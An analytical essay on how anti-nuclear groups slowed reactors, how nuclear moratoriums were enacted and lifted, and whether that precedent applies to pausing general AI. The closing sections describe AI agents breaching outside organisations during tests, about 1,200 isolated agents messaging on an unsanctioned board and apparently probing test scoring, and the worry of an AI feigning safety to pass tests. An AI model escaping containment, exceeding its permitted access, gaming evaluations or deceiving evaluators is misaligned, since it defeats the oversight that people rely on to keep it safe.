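The same interventions that delayed reactors sometimes made them safer. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nobody had shown that emergency cooling systems would work in a real accident. The Atomic Energy Commission held hearings for about 18 months, and an alliance of sixty groups took part. The commission then set new standards for the systems and applied them even to reactors that already had licences. The hearings also brought out evidence that the commission had pressured its own doubters, which helped persuade Congress to replace it with a separate regulator.

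Officials have acknowledged the groups' contribution. Ehrlich wrote that many interventions had helped publicise important safety and environmental issues. Ivan Selin, then chairman of the NRC, praised watchdog groups in 1992, though he had little to gain from flattering them.

After allowing for reactors' age and design, Benson found that those that spent 10% longer under review for an operating licence later reported about 4% fewer safety incidents. Most of these incidents were minor, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that failed to work as intended. Fewer incidents may mean a lower chance of a meltdown, but his data can't show that. Careful utilities may also have had fewer incidents for other reasons.

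If the reactors would have replaced coal, the groups' pressure probably saved fewer lives than it lost. Preventing one accident as deadly as Fukushima (about 2,300 deaths, by the prefecture's count) would have saved about as many people as coal would kill in 14 months while replacing ten reactors. But this comparison leaves out the homes and land that people lose in such an accident, and the pressure might have prevented a much worse one. The safety benefit also came only from interventions that raised real faults. Refusing to plan an evacuation at Shoreham kept a finished reactor from running without making any other reactor safer.

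### How much of the stagnation the groups caused

Ehrlich's figures give a rough estimate of the delay that American opponents had caused by 1977. Licensing ran ten months late and construction 26, for a total of 36 months. Public participation accounted for about six of those months, and courts and referendums for about three more. If opponents caused all nine, they were responsible for a quarter of the delay. Their true share could be lower, because some court cases and ballot measures had little to do with them, or higher, because they also helped to bring about the stricter rules that Ehrlich counted separately. The figures also leave out later delays, since most of the reactors were far from finished and the worst delays came after Three Mile Island.

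No one can calculate exactly how much of the stagnation the groups caused, even in principle, because the causes multiplied each other. For example, an 18-month delay on a $1 billion debt costs about $76 million at 5% interest and $233 million at 15%. Opponents might have caused the delay, but they didn't set the interest rate, and there is no correct way to divide the cost between the two.

A reasonable guess is that organised opposition accounts for between a tenth and a third of the American stagnation, counting its influence on regulators and state governments. The share is fairly certain to be below half, because orders collapsed when demand did and cost overruns have continued long after the protests faded. The exact range is much less certain, because we can't observe what would have happened without the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit or the hearings on emergency cooling. Someone who thinks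 those two events drove most of the later regulation could defend a figure near the top of the range or somewhat above it.

The groups deserve more credit or blame for the closure of working reactors. Germany's phase-out probably would not have happened without the anti-nuclear movement and the party that grew out of it. In Italy, campaigners used fear after Chernobyl to win a vote that ended the country's nuclear industry.

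## How legal restrictions on nuclear power were written, defended and lifted

Opponents mostly slowed reactors indirectly, through longer hearings and higher borrowing costs, but in some places they also won laws banning new reactors. These laws are good evidence of how restrictions end, because many state the conditions for lifting them and legislators have had to vote in public on whether to keep them.

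Sixteen American states have restricted new reactors since the 1970s, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Some ban them outright, some require approval by the legislature or a public vote, and some make builders wait for a permanent federal repository for nuclear waste (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?*, 2026). Only the waste laws are meant to end when circumstances change, in this case when a repository becomes available.

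### California's condition

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have restricted existing reactors as well as new ones. David Pesonen, who had fought the Bodega Bay plant in the 1960s, led the campaign for it. Shortly before the vote the legislature passed milder laws covering only new plants, and voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. The moratorium those laws created was therefore a compromise that gave stricter opponents less than they had wanted.

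The main provision, *Section 25524.2* (2019) of the California Public Resources Code, bars new reactors until the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The law requires only an approved method, so a repository need not be operating. The California Energy Commission, which licenses power stations, must then find that the method has been approved and report to the legislature. Either house can reject the finding by majority vote within 100 legislative days. If the Commission reconsiders and repeats its finding, both houses must pass a statute to block it.

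This law is much better drafted than the Sierra Club's 1974 conditions, because it defines disposal and specifies who decides. But it sets no deadline and gives California no way to obtain the federal approval that everything else depends on. The Energy Commission has never made the finding, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). The legislature could have repealed the law at any time without waiting for federal approval. Another section of the same code still declares it state policy to encourage nuclear energy wherever feasible.

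Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They argued that federal law left nuclear regulation to the federal government, and the trial judge agreed. He also found that the utilities would revive their plans for reactors if the law were struck down. That is some evidence that the moratorium mattered, though the utilities had an interest in saying so and reactor orders had stopped across the country by then. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1981). The heading of that ruling shows that NRDC joined the case to defend the law.

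The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (April 1983). Under the ruling, only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense. California said its purpose was economic, because if spent fuel had nowhere to go, storage pools could fill up and force reactors to close, which would make nuclear power an unpredictable investment. The Court accepted this "avowed" purpose without examining the legislators' actual motives. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the result but complained that the reasoning gave states little useful guidance.

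The economic worry was partly right. Reactor owners moved older fuel into steel and concrete casks, so the reactors didn't have to close for lack of space, but taxpayers have paid billions of dollars for the storage.

The ruling also complicates the charge that opponents switched from safety to cost in bad faith. A state risked losing in court if it banned reactors because they were dangerous, but could win if it banned them because they were a bad investment. Opponents' lawyers therefore had a strong reason to talk about cost, whatever worried them most. This makes the shift weaker evidence that opponents were dishonest, and also weaker evidence that cost was their real concern.

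### The fight over Yucca Mountain

Supporters of nuclear power make the harsher accusation that the groups demanded a repository and then fought the only one on offer. This fits NRDC best, because NRDC defended California's law in court and later spent years suing to stop the Yucca Mountain repository. If the NRC had licensed that site, California's condition would probably have been met, because the law requires only an approved disposal method.

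The groups had a serious case against Yucca Mountain. Congress had first planned to compare several sites, but in 1987 it told the Energy Department to study only this one. The rock is fractured and contains enough air and moisture to corrode metal. In the 1990s scientists found traces of chlorine-36 from nuclear weapons tests deep in the mountain, which suggested that some rainwater had travelled hundreds of metres down in about fifty years. A later team couldn't reproduce the result. The Energy Department's design relied on corrosion-resistant canisters and on titanium shields to keep water off them. Workers would install the shields only when the repository closed, perhaps a century later. Opponents thought the need for these barriers showed that the mountain itself couldn't contain the waste.

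Their best argument was that the Environmental Protection Agency had limited radiation doses from the repository for only 10,000 years, although the highest doses were likely to come much later. The National Academy of Sciences had advised setting the limit for the period of greatest risk, within about a million years. Nevada, NRDC and others sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court agreed that the agency had wrongly departed from the Academy's advice. The groups were right on this point, and the lawsuit led the agency to issue a stricter, million-year standard in 2008.

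NRC staff finished their technical review of Yucca Mountain in January 2015 and found that the design met the dose limits, including the million-year one. They still didn't recommend allowing construction, because the Energy Department lacked the necessary land and water rights and more environmental work remained. The commissioners never ruled on the application. A group could reasonably have opposed the site in 2002 because the safety standard was too weak, but after 2015 it needed to explain why the staff's conclusion was wrong.

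The groups didn't stop the project by themselves. Nevada fought it for decades, and its senator Harry Reid was Senate majority leader when the Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010. The administration called the site unworkable but didn't claim it was unsafe. *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, also attributes the loss of funding in 2011 to the state's opposition. The Senate committee's account also cites technical trouble, poor management and weak quality control. The 2004 lawsuit contributed to the delay, but Nevada would have sued even without the groups.

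A group can want safe disposal of nuclear waste and still oppose a particular site. NRDC has said that it supports burying the waste deep underground, with stricter standards and the host state's consent. That position is coherent, and Finland's progress suggests it is possible. It would be more convincing if NRDC had campaigned as hard for a replacement site as it did against Yucca Mountain.

Some opponents plainly saw a tactical advantage. In late 2009, after attempts to lift bans had failed in six states, one opponent predicted a harder year for the industry's lobbyists because the freeze on Yucca Mountain had "taken long-term waste disposal off the table" (Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*). The remark shows opponents understood how the condition worked, though it doesn't prove anyone fought the repository for that reason. In 2011 and 2015, campaigners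 also filed ballot proposals to extend California's disposal condition to reactors already running. The proposals would have forced those reactors to stop, because the condition was unmet, as everyone knew.

In 2026 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian group, defended the moratorium by saying that fifty years had brought the country "no closer to a responsible solution" (Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*). This treats a political failure as a technical one. But the main fault is in the moratorium's condition, because anyone who wanted no reactors in California could preserve the ban by helping to block a repository in Nevada. They could also have honest reasons for blocking it, so their motive is nearly impossible to check.

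### Lawsuits over waste and ageing reactors

The lack of a repository also gave opponents a way to challenge federal licences. The NRC had long issued them on the assumption that a repository would eventually exist. New York, New Jersey, NRDC and others argued that it had to consider what would happen if nobody ever built one, and in 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The NRC stopped making final licensing decisions for two years, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It resumed licensing after publishing a more thorough study, which the same court upheld in 2016.

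Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club lost their most recent case on 21 July 2026. It concerned the renewal of reactor licences, which initially last up to forty years. The NRC can extend them by twenty years at a time, and by the end of 2024, 85 of the country's 94 operating reactors had at least one renewal. To avoid repeating work for each plant, the NRC settles many environmental questions in one general study. In the 2024 version, the NRC concluded that the expected impact of severe accidents (their probability multiplied by their consequences) is "small". The two groups argued that the NRC hadn't properly considered how ageing parts and climate change could make accidents more likely.

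In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel rejected the petition. The NRC's newer risk estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious ones it had used in 1996, and it had classed even the 1996 risks as small. Other factors the NRC examined could raise the risk four- or fivefold, which would still leave it at least 24 times lower than the 1996 estimates. The judges noted that nobody had estimated, or even speculated, that climate change could use up much of that margin.

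The groups' lawyer, Diane Curran, replied that the NRC had never shown "a shred of evidence" that it had evaluated the effect of climate change on accidents (Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing* (2026)). She has a point about the method, because a large margin is only reassuring if the estimate behind it is sound. An average can also hide an unusual plant, and Beyond Nuclear names Oconee in South Carolina, which sits downstream of two large dams. But that is a reason to study Oconee closely, and the ruling lets opponents ask the NRC to waive the general finding for a plant with special circumstances.

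A 2025 Supreme Court decision required the judges to defer to the agency if its choices were reasonable, so they did not rule that old reactors are safe. The groups haven't changed their position since losing. They had already asked for a hearing on a second renewal at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club's *Hearing Request, Petition to Intervene, and Request to Hold Proceeding in Abeyance* (2025)), and Beyond Nuclear says it will keep fighting there, at Oconee and at North Anna in Virginia.

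### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany's moratorium had a fixed end date, unlike California's. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel imposed a three-month suspension of the reactor lifetime extensions that her government had granted the year before. The seven oldest reactors had to shut down while experts reviewed safety, and an eighth was already offline.

The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures, though some older ones were vulnerable to an aircraft crash. A separate ethics commission, with members from the churches, universities, politics and business, recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. It argued that the worst possible accident was unacceptable when less dangerous sources of energy were available. On 30 June the Bundestag voted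 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the eight that were already idle never restarted. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted to close them sooner.

So the technical review didn't settle the question it was set up to answer. Merkel, a physicist who had supported nuclear power, said that an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. She also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg that March, which her party lost to a coalition led by the Greens. Her changed view and the election probably both mattered. A good safety review also can't refute the ethics commission's argument about worst cases.

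The utilities challenged the phase-out in court. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of it but said the owners deserved compensation for some of their losses, and the government later agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months. It closed them on 15 April 2023, even though economists had by then estimated that the earlier closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year.

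### Where restrictions have ended

The Energy Department confirms the American changes up to 2023. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists the later ones.

| Place | Date | Earlier restriction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Waste facility needed first | Repealed |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Permanent waste disposal needed first | Repealed |
| Montana | 2021 | Statewide vote | Repealed |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Waste disposal needed first | Repealed |
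| Connecticut | 2022 | Waste disposal needed first | New reactors allowed at the existing Millstone plant |
| Illinois | 2023 | Waste disposal needed first | Reactors of up to 300 megawatts allowed |
| Sweden | January 2024 | At most ten reactors, at existing sites | Both limits removed |
| Belgium | May 2025 | Phase-out and a ban on new reactors | Repealed |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Limit of 300 megawatts | Repealed |
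| New Jersey | April 2026 | Safe waste disposal needed first | Repealed |

Illinois legislators passed the full repeal in October 2025, which is why the Nuclear Innovation Alliance dates it to that year, but Governor JB Pritzker signed it in January 2026. Sources also disagree on how many states still have bans. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts eight, while GAIN, a national laboratory programme, counted twelve in December 2025 in its *State Activites in Nuclear Overview* (2025). The larger figure appears to include New Jersey and states with partial bans.

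None of these places lifted its restriction because the conditions set for doing so had been met. Six of the seven American states in the table had required a solution for nuclear waste first, and none got one. Legislators removed or weakened that requirement because they had come to want reactors, or at least the option of building them.

### Persuaded or outvoted?

In February 2026 Lisa Calderon, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced a bill to exempt reactor designs that the NRC had licensed since 2005 from the state's nuclear ban. Building unions, Southern California Edison and pro-nuclear groups supported it. They argued that the state needed steady clean power to reach its climate targets and that newer reactors were safer and produced less waste, according to the Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). Sierra Club California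 and the Union of Concerned Scientists were among the bill's opponents (Davis Vanguard (2026)). The Union of Concerned Scientists' opposition was consistent with its earlier position, which accepted aid only for existing plants.

The opponents won most of what they wanted, and the moratorium remains in place. A separate bill to exempt very small reactors failed in committee on 6 April (GovBuddy's *AB 1757* (2026)). Ten days later, Calderon turned her own bill into an order for a study, due by July 2027. The amended bill passed its first committee 11 to 1, with two members not voting, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill for the study on 30 September (Newsroom America, 2026).

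Sierra Club California and its allies opposed even the study, which they expected to be "biased" and "incomplete". Some of their complaints were fair, and the Senate committee's analyst agreed that the deadline was too short and that the study should cover the cost of guarding spent fuel. They also wanted cost projections for the hundreds of thousands of years that the waste stays dangerous. No economist can meaningfully forecast costs that far ahead, so any study required to do so would look incomplete.

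NRDC isn't listed among the bill's supporters or opponents in the Senate analysis. Ralph Cavanagh, whose name is on the 1983 brief defending the moratorium, told Bloomberg that lifting it probably wouldn't matter, because no Californian utility had "the slightest interest" in building reactors. If he is right, the ban now has little practical effect, which may be why NRDC stayed out of the debate. Neither his comment nor NRDC's absence from the lists shows that they think the law was a mistake.

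In Illinois, opponents made concessions as part of a bargain. Pritzker vetoed a broad repeal in 2023, then signed a version limited to small reactors. The full repeal was part of a large energy act that also funded batteries and efficiency. Environmental groups, including the Sierra Club's Illinois chapter, had campaigned for the act because of those other measures. Dave Kraft, who runs the Nuclear Energy Information Service in Chicago, doesn't seem to have softened his opposition. In 2009 he compared building reactors without a waste facility to building a skyscraper without bathrooms, and in 2026 his organisation opposed California's study.

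New Jersey's government did reverse its position on nuclear power. The state had opposed renewing the licence of its Oyster Creek reactor, and it was one of the states that won the 2012 court case against the NRC over nuclear waste. Mikie Sherrill became governor in January 2026 after a campaign dominated by electricity prices, and she signed the repeal on 8 April. Offshore wind projects had stalled, and the crowded state has little room for large solar farms. But the reversal was mostly a change of people, because different officials had fought the NRC in 2012.

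Belgium is the clearest example of an opponent acting against her own party's policy. Tinne Van der Straeten, a Green, was energy minister when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and within weeks her government agreed to keep two reactors running for another ten years. It did so because of the gas supply, not because of any new information about radiation or accidents. When parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025, by 102 votes to 8 with 31 abstentions, her party voted against the repeal.

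On this evidence, most restrictions ended because their defenders were outvoted or accepted repeal in exchange for something else. Few defenders were persuaded, and those who were cited energy supply or the climate. The people who changed position were mainly legislators and governors. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) reported that some wanted to replace jobs in coal towns as well as cut carbon. By 2026, many were worried about demand from data centres. We can't tell from votes how many members of anti-nuclear groups quietly changed their minds and stopped writing to their representatives. But the organisations that spoke for them mostly gave the same advice after fifty years, and restrictions ended where legislators stopped following it.

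## Whether the nuclear precedent carries over to general AI

Two essays from 2023 contain most of the argument that nuclear power holds a lesson for AI. One uses anti-nuclear activists as a warning about overconfidence, and the other uses reactor policy to show how a temporary halt could become permanent.

### Overconfident activists and endless pauses

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety, wrote *Should GPT exist?* (2023) in response to people who thought chatbots like ChatGPT should be shut down. He wrote that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt absolutely sure they were doing the right thing, and that he had never read of one who had doubts. In his account, they tied reactors up in bureaucracy, forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so created the conditions for today's climate crisis.

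Aaronson wanted people to "hold our fire" until they knew more about AI. He said the nuclear story might have another twist, for instance if global warming turned out to be preventing an ice age. This warning against certainty applies equally to people who are sure that AI will go well. A month later, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), he asked supporters of a six-month pause how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and why the same caution wouldn't apply forever. He added that one major human tragedy caused by this kind of AI model might be enough for him to support a pause.

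In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law out of fear, like people's current fear of human cloning. They could extend a pause that was meant to be short, as Germany did after Fukushima. Or they could regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, which is roughly how he sees American nuclear policy.

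Barnett expected governments to extend a short pause by default. The main fear about advanced AI is that a system will hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, so a company may be unable to prove its system safe for decades or longer. Computer hardware would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capability, which governments might not dare to allow. But he acknowledged that some pauses end quickly, such as the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

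His German example is weaker than it looks, because Germany was returning to a phase-out it had loosened only months earlier, not simply forgetting to end a temporary measure.

### The argument in premises

Neither writer sets out a formal argument against AI safety groups, but one can be assembled from the two essays:

1. Anti-nuclear groups were certain that they were preventing a disaster.
2. They caused much of the stagnation of nuclear power.
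3. The stagnation did more harm than the missing reactors would have done.
4. The groups kept defending restrictions after the evidence for them had weakened.
5. General AI resembles nuclear power in the ways that matter.
6. Therefore, AI safety groups that win a restriction on general AI will probably do more harm than good, and will defend it for too long.

The first premise is overstated. The Sierra Club's board was divided over its 1974 policy and had accepted a reactor site eight years earlier. The premise better fits the activist leaders surveyed in 1980. The Club later called its opposition unequivocal, so a movement can evidently begin with doubts and lose them.

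The second premise is mostly wrong for the United States, where organised opposition probably accounts for a tenth to a third of the stagnation. It is much closer to the truth for the German phase-out.

The third premise is right wherever coal replaced nuclear power, but Aaronson's claim about the climate goes too far. If American utilities had built all 124 reactors they cancelled, at about a gigawatt each, and every one had replaced coal, the reactors would have avoided roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than 3% of the world's current emissions from fossil fuels. If the groups caused a third of those cancellations, their share is below 1%. Counting Europe and the reactors that utilities never ordered would raise the figure, but most of the climate problem would exist without the anti-nuclear movement.

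The fourth premise has the best support. Safety studies changed few official positions, and most restrictions ended because legislators overruled or bargained with their defenders. But the premise applies only to claims about safety, since the groups' objections about waste and weapons didn't depend on those studies.

The fifth premise has drawn most of the replies.

### Ruin, survival and success

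The blogger Scott Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power. He thinks building reactors at full speed might have caused another Chernobyl or two, but would have saved tens of thousands of lives a year. He doesn't think the lesson carries over to AI, and he uses a problem about betting to explain why.

Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can call a coin flip correctly 75% of the time and may bet any amount at double or nothing. Each dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average, but if she bets everything five times in a row, she has a 76% chance of losing all her money. She should bet half of what she has each time. Alexander applies this reasoning to technology. If society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, some people die in accidents and everyone else is better off. If it tries ten that each have an even chance of destroying everything,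 it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving.

That figure depends heavily on the even odds, which nobody has established for AI. If each technology carried a 10% risk, society would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and at 1% the chance would be 90%. General AI is also one technology rather than ten, although each more capable generation could count as a new bet. But Alexander's main point, that people can be wrong about most technologies and live to correct the mistake, doesn't depend on exact odds.

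Alexander admits that opponents of every technology may have an argument for why it is a special case, as opponents of reactors did. But even the worst official estimates for a reactor accident fell far short of killing everyone, so building reactors never meant risking everything. Nobody can set a similar upper limit on the harm from general AI.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied nuclear power for AI Impacts, addresses the opposite fear, that stopping AI would be disastrous. Barnett had argued that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips about ten times more expensive, they would be back to their old price within about a decade. Heninger asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person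 might have predicted a nuclear war or an Orwellian state. Instead, regulators made reactors uneconomic, the economy probably grew somewhat more slowly, and other industries carried on.

Heninger is right that society survived, although the German closures alone caused about 1,100 deaths a year. He acknowledges that his historical evidence mostly concerns pauses of around fifty years and that he has much less evidence about longer ones. It is harder to know whether ordinary regulation could control software, which people can copy in seconds. Heninger points out that training the leading models takes vast numbers of chips from very few suppliers, and he expects progress in algorithms to slow once money and talent leave the field. Both points make a ban of a few decades more plausible than Barnett suggests.

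In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison treats nuclear power as an encouraging example. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, wanted to know whether protesters had ever restrained a technology with powerful backers. He estimates that protests raised the probability of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. This is a rough guess, since he spent only a few hours on each case, and he wrongly says that Italy never had nuclear power. He did not assess whether the protesters' goals were right. A commenter who thought many of them had been misguided suggested learning from their tactics anyway, and Harrison agreed. He acknowledged, but left open, the broader question of whether the comparison should make people worry about how well AI activists reason.

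One of his other cases points the opposite way from Aaronson's. In the 1970s, NRDC helped publicise the finding that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer. The first American bans followed in 1977, and Friends of the Earth later ran a boycott in Britain. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 showed that the danger was real. So two organisations that opposed reactors were right about CFCs at around the same time. Someone judging the danger of AI from past campaigns could reach either answer, depending on which campaign they chose.

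### What researchers have used the comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and safety regulation within a country. None of these is about what campaign groups do after they win a restriction, and much of the material concerns nuclear weapons rather than power stations.

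Several works on domestic safety treat the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator, while Barnett treats American nuclear regulation as a warning. These views are compatible, because a regulator can keep reactors safe and still make them too expensive to build.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are very different. For example, many people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Critics replied that inspectors can't monitor software as they monitor uranium, which led some researchers to suggest controlling advanced chips instead. Hatz also notes the limits of arguing from a single history that nobody can rerun with one thing changed. Those limits apply equally to lessons about campaign groups.

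### How pauses go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. It could push AI work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. A short moratorium could also become what he calls a "de facto permaban".

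Bostrom compares one way this could happen to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time a date for launching a powerful AI arrives, the people in charge think "not today". The delays could continue even if nobody changed their mind, because each new group of decision-makers would have its own reasons to wait, as long as its members were neither very old nor very ill. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but might not if a single dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

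The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who pauses. If a leading AI company delays its own system to run more safety checks, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the technology. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk, because development could not continue anywhere.

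The nuclear record fits this fairly well. A mass movement backed Germany's phase-out, which lasted until the final reactor closed. But Belgium and several American states dropped their restrictions after decades, so even a stigmatised technology can recover. Some supporters of an AI pause object that many items on Bostrom's list describe a pause that failed, and that a successful one would end when countries agreed it was safe to continue. Reaching that agreement would require evidence that a worldwide ban could make hard to get.

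### A worldwide ban would leave no safety record

Evidence about reactors kept accumulating during California's moratorium because plants kept running in France, Japan, other American states and California itself. The world now has roughly 20,000 reactor-years of experience, and legislators could look up how often reactors melt down. A worldwide ban on general AI would produce no such record, so after twenty years its defenders could correctly say that nobody had shown these systems to be safe.

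If one country banned general AI, evidence could still accumulate elsewhere, but the ban would protect that country much less than a ban on reactors would. A reactor accident does most of its harm within a few hundred miles, so a country that banned reactors could protect its own people while others gathered the evidence. If a general AI could escape human control, it would threaten people everywhere, so a country that banned it would still face most of the danger while others kept developing it.

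Research could continue during a ban. One commenter on Barnett's essay compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory work, and suggested that experts could then approve particular kinds of AI once convinced they were safe. This would help, but Bostrom expects safety research to make the most progress once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. A ban on building the system would therefore prevent the most useful tests.

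A good safety record might be weaker evidence about AI than about reactors. If reactors melted down once every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of 3,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would be only about 5%, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence that the true rate was lower. But Alexander worries about an AI that pretends to work well until it can do the most damage. Such an AI would pass its tests and build the same clean record as a safe one, so researchers would need some way to examine how it reaches its decisions, a problem reactor regulators never faced.

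### What people would give up

A kilowatt-hour from coal is as useful as one from a reactor, so researchers could estimate the harm from closing nuclear plants. They can't make a comparable estimate of the harm from going without general AI, because nobody knows what it would do.

Bostrom thinks general AI could do an enormous amount of good. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a sufficiently capable AI might learn to treat. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that such an AI kills everyone immediately, then on these assumptions launching it would raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about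 97%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, so it is not a recommendation. Bostrom's later models often favour waiting a few years for safety work. He also counts only people who already exist. In 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be justified if future generations counted and the delay made extinction less likely. Haggstrom nevertheless calls the new paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

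A simpler calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose general AI would prevent all of those deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then save lives on average if it reduced the risk of disaster by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction about a tenth as large would be enough. If it would prevent all of them, a needless delay would be far deadlier than anything the anti-nuclear groups did.

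There are good reasons to doubt the optimistic assumption. Heninger notes that policymakers don't know that general AI will bring these benefits, only that someone says it will, and that such promises are hard to tell apart from the hype around other technologies. Nuclear power was hyped too, as when the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1954 that electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Tool AI could also provide some of the medical benefits, for example by helping scientists design drugs, without anyone building a system that acts on its own for months. The more of these benefits tool AI can provide, the fewer would be lost by banning general AI.

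The lack of a close substitute also makes a ban harder to maintain. Harrison points out that DuPont came to support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to profit from selling replacements, whereas AI companies have no obvious replacement for their most advanced models. Barnett compares a country that breaks an AI pause to a tax haven, though the country might become far richer than a tax haven does. If the rewards for breaking a ban are that large, the ban is more likely to collapse too early than to last too long, which is a reason to worry less about a permanent one.

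### The evidence from 2026

In 2023 Barnett could reasonably complain that arguments for an AI catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with how real systems behaved. There is now more evidence, some of it worrying. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave its own account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

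Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

These incidents show that capable agents can go beyond what their developers allow, and that the barriers meant to contain them can fail. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the reactor failed but the containment building held. The reports of the AI incidents are fairly credible on this point, because the companies had little to gain from exaggerating their own failures. But the incidents don't show that AI will try to harm humanity. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, and Anthropic said that its tests had been misconfigured. The incidents also fall well short of the major tragedy that Aaronson said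 might change his mind.

Barnett had also argued that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and act on it, which he took as a reason for optimism. He was describing how a chatbot treats the people it talks to, so the incidents, which involve agents working on their own, don't refute his argument. But such agents are closer to general AI, and a system that is polite in conversation may still break rules during a long task.

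AI safety groups therefore haven't faced the test that most anti-nuclear groups failed. By about 2006, the evidence had made the worst fears about reactor accidents much harder to defend, but few anti-nuclear groups changed their position because of it. In 2026, some of the evidence on AI moved towards what the safety groups had warned about, so their keeping the same position is almost no indication of whether they would give it up if the evidence turned against them.

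### A claim about organisations

We can't tell from the nuclear record whether general AI is safe. Reactors proved less deadly than many people feared for reasons specific to reactors, such as strong containment buildings and the small doses of radiation that neighbours receive. Those reasons don't apply to software. Someone who thinks general AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe shouldn't lower that figure just because people in 1975 overestimated the danger of nuclear power.

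The nuclear precedent suggests that an AI safety group that wins a restriction will probably go on defending it after the safety evidence for it has weakened. The reasons aren't specific to nuclear power. An AI safety group can also attract staff who share its view and lose those who don't, worry about offending its donors, and set conditions that nobody can check. But this is only a tendency, based mainly on one movement, and not every group follows it. NRDC and the Union of Concerned Scientists both softened their positions on existing reactors.

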